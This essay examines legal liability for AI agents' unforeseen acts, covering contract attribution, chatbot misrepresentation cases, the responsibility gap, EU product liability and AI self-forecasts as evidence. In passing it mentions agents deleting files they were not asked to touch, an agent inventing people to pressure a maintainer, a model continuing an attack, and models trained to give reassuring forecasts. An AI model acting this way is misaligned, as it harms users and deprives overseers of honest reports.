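In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast because he predicts that he will be unable to resist the Sirens' song. The engineer can tie her agent to the mast without any prediction from it, in several ways:

- She can restrict its permissions. An agent with no access to the password file will keep a promise not to open it.
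- She and her client can use escrow, in which a third party holds the payment and releases it only when the repaired service passes agreed tests.
- They can write the terms into a program that makes the payment automatically when the tests pass.
- Her company can stand behind the promise by agreeing to compensate the client if the agent fails.

Each method covers only part of what a promise might include. Blocking a file does not stop the agent from getting round the restriction another way, and escrow protects the client's money but does not get the login service repaired. A payment program enforces only what it can measure, so an agent that cheats on the tests would still trigger the payment. UNCITRAL (2025), the UN's trade law commission, also notes in a guide to its model law that the program may not contain the contract's terms. The code often just carries out an agreement that the parties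 wrote down elsewhere.

Compensation is the most flexible of these, since a company can offer it for almost any promise. It works only if the client can find the company and make it pay, and that depends on the law.

### How contract law treats automated undertakings

Courts and legislatures mostly ask whose promise a machine's output was, rather than whether the machine can make one. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every US state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999). West Virginia's version provides that two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act also recognises contracts that electronic agents form, as long as the agents' actions are legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

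The commission's Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in 2024 as a template that countries can choose to enact, takes a similar approach. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who used the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. An unexpected outcome is not by itself a reason to deny that attribution. UNCITRAL describes automated systems as tools that have no will of their own.

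Article 8, which is optional, makes an exception for some surprises. The other party cannot rely on an action if two things hold:

1. The person using the system could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

Suppose the engineer's company uses an AI agent to sell maintenance contracts worth £10,000 a year, and the agent offers one for £1. The customer should realise that something has gone wrong, so he probably could not hold the company to the price. If the agent offered an unauthorised 15% discount instead, the customer would have no reason to be suspicious, and the exception would not apply.

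A self-forecast could affect the first condition. If the agent had warned that it sometimes invents discounts, the company would find it harder to argue that nobody could have expected one, so the warning would count against the company rather than the agent.

The Singapore case of *Quoine v B2C2* (2020) arose from unexpected trades by simpler programs. A fault in the pricing software of Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, removed most normal offers from its market. The trading firm B2C2 had programmed a very high fallback price, and its program sold Ether at about 250 times the usual rate. Quoine reversed the trades, although its own terms described completed trades as irreversible. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that a majority of the judges held Quoine liable for the reversal.

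Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers were mistaken about the price and B2C2 knew it. But nobody at B2C2 was aware of the trades when they happened, so the majority asked what the programmer had known. *Algorithmic Contracts* explains that the mistake would have mattered if he had foreseen, or should have foreseen, that a buyer would be mistaken and had designed the program to exploit this. It would also have mattered if someone had noticed the problem before the trades and let the program run. One judge dissented and would have asked whether the mistake would have been obvious to a reasonable person.

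The majority's test suits deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. It is harder to apply to a language model, because no programmer chooses the prices it might offer.

### Chatbots that mislead customers

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a Canadian small-claims body, considered a claim about a chatbot on the airline's website. The chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt paid full price, flew and then applied, but the airline refused because it did not allow applications after travel. The tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. It called the airline's apparent suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions "a remarkable submission".

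The tribunal decided this case as negligent misrepresentation, though many people describe it as a case about a chatbot's promise. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the information on its website was accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on that information, so it did not matter whether the chatbot could make a contract.

A later Chinese ruling, by contrast, did not hold a developer to a promise its chatbot had made. *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026) reports that a chatbot gave a user named Liang false information about a university. When he objected, it promised him 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost in December 2025. The court held that an AI system cannot make a legally binding expression of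 intent. According to Sixth Tone, it added that the developer had not authorised the system to express intent on its behalf. It also found that the developer had taken reasonable care, partly by warning users about errors. Neither side appealed.

The two rulings had different outcomes, but they can be reconciled. Neither treated the chatbot as a party that could owe anything itself. The airline's chatbot gave customers plausible information about the airline's own fares, whereas Liang was using a general chatbot that made an absurd bet. Article 8 of the Model Law might well have protected the developer too, since a reasonable user would have doubted that the developer meant to offer the money.

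The cases in between remain unsettled. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses a shop whose chatbot let a customer talk it into an 80% discount. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit, so no court decided whether the chatbot had apparent authority, which would require that the shop had given customers good reason to think the chatbot could set prices. Utah's consumer protection director told KSL that "the chatbot did it" would not excuse deceptive practices there. Businesses can reduce the uncertainty by agreeing in advance on who bears the risk, and *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides standard terms for this.

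### When self-forecasts should matter to someone relying on a promise

A client who has a contract with a solvent company usually has little reason to care whether the company's agent can predict its own behaviour. If the agent fails to do what was promised, the company owes her a remedy, just as it would if a delivery van broke down. The company needs an accurate forecast more than she does. If it makes twenty promises and pays £500 for each one that its agent breaks, a 10% failure rate will cost it £1,000 on average. If the agent forecast a 1% failure rate, the company would set aside only £100. But the company can use its records to correct such an error, as the engineer could with her agent's forecasts of success.

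A self-forecast is also useful if it comes early enough for people to change their plans. An agent that reports on Wednesday that it will probably miss Friday's deadline gives the client time to arrange a substitute, even though the warning does not release the agent from its promise. Such warnings help only if the agent's forecasts distinguish well between the deadlines it will miss and those it will meet.

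Self-forecasts would matter most for promises that nobody can enforce, or make good once broken. An agent that answers a hospital's emails may need access to patients' records, so the hospital cannot block that access, and no payment would make a disclosed diagnosis secret again. The hospital would want to know whether the agent will keep its promise of confidentiality, but models' denials that they would break a rule have so far been uninformative. Until an agent's forecasts have proved accurate on such questions, the hospital would do better to give it only the records that each email requires.

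## Who is liable when an AI system's act was not foreseen

A client with a contract can usually claim compensation whether or not anyone foresaw the failure, but people without a contract are in a weaker position. Suppose the engineer's agent is repairing the login service of a photo-storage site and deletes a customer's family pictures, which nobody at her company or at the agent's developer expected. To get compensation from either company, the customer will usually have to show that someone was careless or that a product was defective. Either claim may depend partly on what people could have foreseen.

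### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible for some of the things that learning machines do:

1. Someone is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it, and control requires knowing how it will behave.
2. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine knows this and passes the knowledge to the operator in a manual. If the machine behaves as described, the operator is responsible for the results. If it does not, the manufacturer is.
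3. A machine that keeps learning while it works changes its own behaviour, so neither of them can predict what it will do.
4. Neither of them is therefore responsible for it, and nor is anyone else.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift will eventually minimise the average wait, but cannot predict what it will do on a particular afternoon. Because the lift learns by trial and error, it has to make some errors, so Matthias does not count the delay as a flaw in the product. He also thinks society will not give up such machines, and so has to find a way to deal with the gap.

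The engineer's agent may keep the same parameters throughout a job, but random sampling and the contents of its context can make a single act just as hard to predict. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) restates the argument for such agents. Neither the developer nor even the user who wrote the prompt can predict what the agent will do, and the agent cannot be held liable for the act because it is not a legal person.

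### Foreseeing a kind of harm

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes two camps in the debate that followed. Fatalists think nothing can close the gap, while deflationists think existing institutions can cope with it.

A common reply to Matthias is that people can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing the particular act. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She could not have predicted the seizure and had no control over the car once it began. But she knew the risk when she decided to drive, so most people would hold her responsible. Similarly, a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon knows it may kill civilians, even if he cannot know when or where.

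Matthias anticipated part of this reply. He accepts that manufacturers may be able to predict a machine's behaviour statistically, for example that 97% of lifts will perform within 1% of their best. But he says in a footnote that this does not guarantee against errors and so does not help settle who is responsible. That standard seems too strict, because the driver also has only a rough probability. If a company knows that its agent deletes the wrong files in one job out of ten, it can decide whether to take precautions without knowing which job will go wrong.

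The reply works only if someone could have foreseen that kind of harm, and people can disagree about how broadly to define the kind. Before July 2026, most companies could have foreseen that an agent might misuse its access, but few would have expected one to invent several people to pressure a software maintainer. Now that AISI has published its account of that incident, a developer would find it harder to call such an act unforeseeable. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* accepts that there may still be a gap in responsibility when nobody could have foreseen the consequences.

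*Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) goes further and calls the problem of responsibility a "nonproblem". It argues that society should focus on giving people the right incentives, and cites strict liability, under which someone can owe compensation without being at fault. A manufacturer that has to pay for the harm its machines cause has a reason to make them safer. Strict liability can settle who pays, but a victim may also want to know whether anyone did wrong. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that society can do without a culprit, since a programmer can prevent a repeat by fixing the system and a funeral can affirm a dead person's worth, though a bereaved family might reasonably want more.

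### Negligence and product liability

In a negligence claim, the claimant has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Foreseeability limits liability in two ways. A company is careless only if a reasonable company in its position would have recognised the risk and guarded against it, and it is liable only for harm that results from the risks that made its conduct careless. If the engineer's company gave the agent unrestricted access to the photo store, accidental deletion was an obvious risk. The customer does not have to show that anyone could have predicted which command would delete her pictures.

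A claimant in a product liability case does not have to prove carelessness, but she must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her harm. Foreseeability can still matter. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) explains that the main American test for a defective design is whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks. It adds that American courts have often refused to treat software as a product, which leaves claimants with negligence claims. That may be changing, since in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) a federal court in Florida let a product liability claim against a chatbot company continue because the claim concerned the chatbot's design as well as what the chatbot said.

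European law is clearer about software. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, including AI systems that run in the cloud, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells can be liable for the software's defects.

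Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that the new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after that date. They protect only natural persons and only against certain kinds of damage.

| Harm from a defective agent | Does the directive cover it? |
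|---|---|
| Physical injury, or medically certified psychological harm | Yes |
| Deletion of private photographs | Yes, unless the owner can restore them at no cost |
| Deletion of a company's customer records | No |
| Disclosure of a patient's diagnosis | Not by itself |
| Money lost in a bad trade | Not by itself |

The customer who lost her family pictures could therefore use the directive, but she would still have to show that the agent was defective. The European Commission's 2022 proposal, quoted in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, defined a defective product as one that lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. It required courts to consider foreseeable misuse and any ability of the product to keep learning after deployment. An agent's learning would be a reason to examine its safety more closely, whereas Matthias treated it as a reason to excuse the manufacturer.

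The directive also treats a product as within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, as the developer of a cloud-based agent normally can. Matthias, by contrast, argues that manufacturers lose control as their machines learn. Foresight still matters under the directive, because a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

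Losses that the directive does not cover still depend on contracts and on national rules, which often require fault. For example, JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses that their AI agents cause, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). The Commission had proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps this left and the calls for new legislation after recent incidents with AI agents. Members of the European Parliament disagree about whether to bring such rules back, according to Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026).

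### California's limit on blaming the machine

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), usually called AB 316, rules out one defence that the responsibility gap might suggest. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

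The ban is narrow because the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Business groups had worried that an earlier version might exclude such evidence, and the Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify the point. Under the ban, the engineer's company could not avoid liability by arguing that the agent deleted the pictures on its own initiative, but it could still argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen the deletion.

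The law may not change the outcome of many cases. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no defendant who had used the banned defence successfully, and cited Air Canada's failed argument about its chatbot as an attempt. Claimants must still prove every element of their case. In a negligence case, much will still depend on what the defendant could have foreseen, and an agent's own forecasts might become evidence of that.

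### Forecasts as evidence of what a company could have known

Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts examine three features of an AI system to find the human choices behind its acts. Its goals would be evidence of what its makers intended, its predictions would be evidence of what they could have foreseen, and its safeguards would be evidence of how much care they took. Courts would analyse the system as if it had intentions and foresight, but only to decide which people or companies were at fault, and the system would not become a legal person.

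The second feature is the most relevant to forecasting. Mukherjee and Chang argue that if an agent's log records a high risk that its next step will break the law, and the agent takes the step anyway, its developer could not credibly claim that the harm was unforeseeable. They compare such logs to a company's internal documents. In *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), for example, the court treated Ford's cost-benefit analyses as evidence that the company knew about the risks of a fuel system.

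Their proposal builds on earlier work. By their account, Andrew Selbst proposed in 2020 that courts should consider what an algorithm can predict when deciding what was foreseeable, and Karni Chagal-Feferkorn argued in 2018 that an algorithm's ability to process information should count as its user's own for this purpose.

The evidence they have in mind is mostly risk scores and warnings that a system generates while it works. Someone usually has to ask for a self-forecast, but a court could use it in a similar way. If the engineer's agent had said that it might delete files it had not been asked to touch, her company would have had notice of the risk. A denial should count for much less, because such denials have so far been uninformative.

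Under the proposal, harm counts as unforeseeable only if neither the system's own predictions nor reasonable inquiry by the developer would have revealed the risk. A developer that skipped basic tests therefore could not use the system's reassuring predictions as an excuse. Mukherjee and Chang do not propose strict liability, so a developer would not be at fault if it had taken reasonable care and the risk was truly unforeseeable.

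Sometimes a system's predictions would not reveal the danger. In October 2023, a collision left a pedestrian trapped under a driverless car run by Cruise. The software wrongly classified the accident as a side collision and pulled the car over, dragging the pedestrian. A court looking for fault in such a case would have to examine the car's design, because the software had not recognised what was happening.

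A forecast might also shift some of the blame to the user. If the agent had warned the engineer that it might delete files and she let it work on the only copy, her company would bear more of the fault. But under American product law, a warning is not generally a substitute for a reasonably safe design. A developer that sold an agent that often deletes files could not rely on the agent's warnings to avoid liability.

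### Weighing the cost of a precaution

Courts sometimes decide whether someone was careless with a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, who set it out in 1947. Failing to take a precaution is careless if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that software to stop the agent from deleting stored pictures costs $50,000, and that losing them all would do $1 million of harm.

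| Source of the probability | P | P × L | Is the precaution required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's self-forecast | 1% | $10,000 | No |
| Its measured rate in tests | 10% | $100,000 | Yes |

The answer changes when the risk reaches 5%, because the expected loss then equals the cost of the precaution. A gap of nine percentage points between forecast and behaviour is plausible, since Blandfort and Pawar found a larger one on average. The calculation assumes that the precaution removes the whole risk. If it only halved a risk of 10%, it would save $50,000 on average, which is what it costs.

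A company that relied in good faith on the 1% forecast could still be liable, because the legal test is what a reasonable company would have believed, and a reasonable company should know by now that such forecasts tend to be too favourable. American product law already treats sellers as knowing what reasonable testing would reveal.

Whether testing is reasonable depends partly on its cost. Suppose the company considers rates of 1% and 10% equally likely. Without a test, the average risk is 5.5%, so it should spend $50,000 on the precaution. If a test revealed the true rate, the company would skip the precaution when the rate was 1%, with an expected loss of $10,000, and spend the $50,000 when it was 10%. Its average cost would fall to $30,000, so a fully reliable test would be worth up to $20,000. About 100 simulated jobs would usually be enough to tell the two rates apart, and for many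 agents they would cost far less than $20,000.

### Companies that would rather not ask

The main danger of using forecasts as evidence is that companies may stop asking for them. A company that asks its agent how likely it is to delete data and records an answer of 10% has created evidence against itself, while a competitor that never asks has no such record. A developer could also train its models to give reassuring answers, which would make the forecasts less useful to engineers.

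Mukherjee and Chang answer a broader objection that their proposal would discourage innovation. They argue that unclear law discourages it more, and that companies could use records of careful testing in their defence. That gives companies a reason to keep such records, but some would still prefer not to have records that could be used against them.

One remedy is to judge every company by what reasonable testing would have shown, whether or not it ran the tests. A company that ran no tests would then gain nothing from having no results on record. Courts would need a standard for reasonable testing, and could start with published guidance such as the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency. They would not have to accept common practice as good enough. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats that lacked radio receivers for weather warnings, Judge Learned Hand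 warned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device.

The doctrine of wilful blindness would help in some cases, because it treats people as knowing something if they suspected it was very likely and deliberately avoided finding out. A company that switched off its logs after several alarming answers might fall under this rule, but one that had never thought about the risk would not. Legislatures could address the second case by requiring developers of high-risk systems to run standard tests and keep the results.

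Strict liability would remove much of the problem, because the company would have to pay for the lost pictures regardless of what it knew. At a true rate of 10%, ignorance would cost it $100,000 on average, while the precaution would cost $50,000, so it would want to find out the rate. It might still avoid asking if a written record could expose it to extra penalties for knowing about the danger.

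Courts would have to guard against hindsight bias. An agent might log thousands of warnings about harms that never happen, and if it then deleted data by accident, the one warning that mentioned deletion would look damning. It would be fairer to treat a warning as a reason to investigate than as proof that the company should have taken precautions.

### Whether the system itself could be responsible

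If an agent could forecast its own behaviour accurately, someone might argue that the agent should answer for what it does. Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, discusses three conditions for responsibility from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit:

- The agent faces a choice that could be right or wrong.
- It has the understanding and evidence to judge the options.
- It has the control needed to choose between them.

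Accurate self-forecasting would help most with the second condition. Suppose a future agent correctly forecasts a 10% chance that it will delete the customer's pictures. If it can refuse the job or ask for its access to be restricted, it is much like the driver with epilepsy, who knew the risk and could have left the car at home. This is the best argument for holding such an agent responsible, but it applies only if the agent can act on its forecast.

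There is also a practical argument for making AI systems legal persons. According to *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), the hardest cases are those in which nobody can identify a human owner. For example, an agent might keep running on paid servers after the person who set it up has disappeared. If the agent were a legal person with its own money or insurance, its victims could sue it. The European Parliament once recommended exploring a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but the European Commission did not adopt the idea.

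The first difficulty is that forecasting an act does not give an agent control over it. Dai argues that a system may be able to represent complex moral judgements without being able to act on them. If Mythos 5 had correctly predicted in AISI's replays that it would continue its attack, that would not have made it more able to stop.

An agent may also be unable to respond to blame in the right way. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that it makes sense to hold someone responsible only if other people's reactions can affect them, mentally or physically, and that current AI systems lack this capacity. After a model does harm, developers can retrain it without blaming it. The chapter does not rule out that a future machine could feel pain, but feeling pain would not be enough to make it responsible, since dogs feel pain and we do not hold them responsible for knocking over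 a vase.

If an AI agent were a legal person, it could pay damages only from the assets people gave it, so a company could avoid paying by assigning risky work to an agent with an empty account. Critics quoted by Mukherjee and Chang warn that electronic persons would become a "legal black hole" for human responsibilities. Compulsory insurance would protect victims, but a legislature could require the agent's operator to buy it without making the agent a person. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI.

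Others think people should remain responsible however well a system can predict itself. Dai argues that we should see the ethically significant behaviour of an AI system as the outcome of a political process, in which people with conflicting aims decide what to build. On this view, we should ask whether those people decided legitimately, and the system's ability to predict itself does not change who decided.

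Matthias would object that this is unfair to people who could not have known what the system would do. Accurate self-forecasts would weaken his objection by giving people that knowledge. If the agent could reliably warn the engineer of a 10% chance that it would delete the pictures, her company would find it very hard to claim that nobody could have foreseen the deletion.
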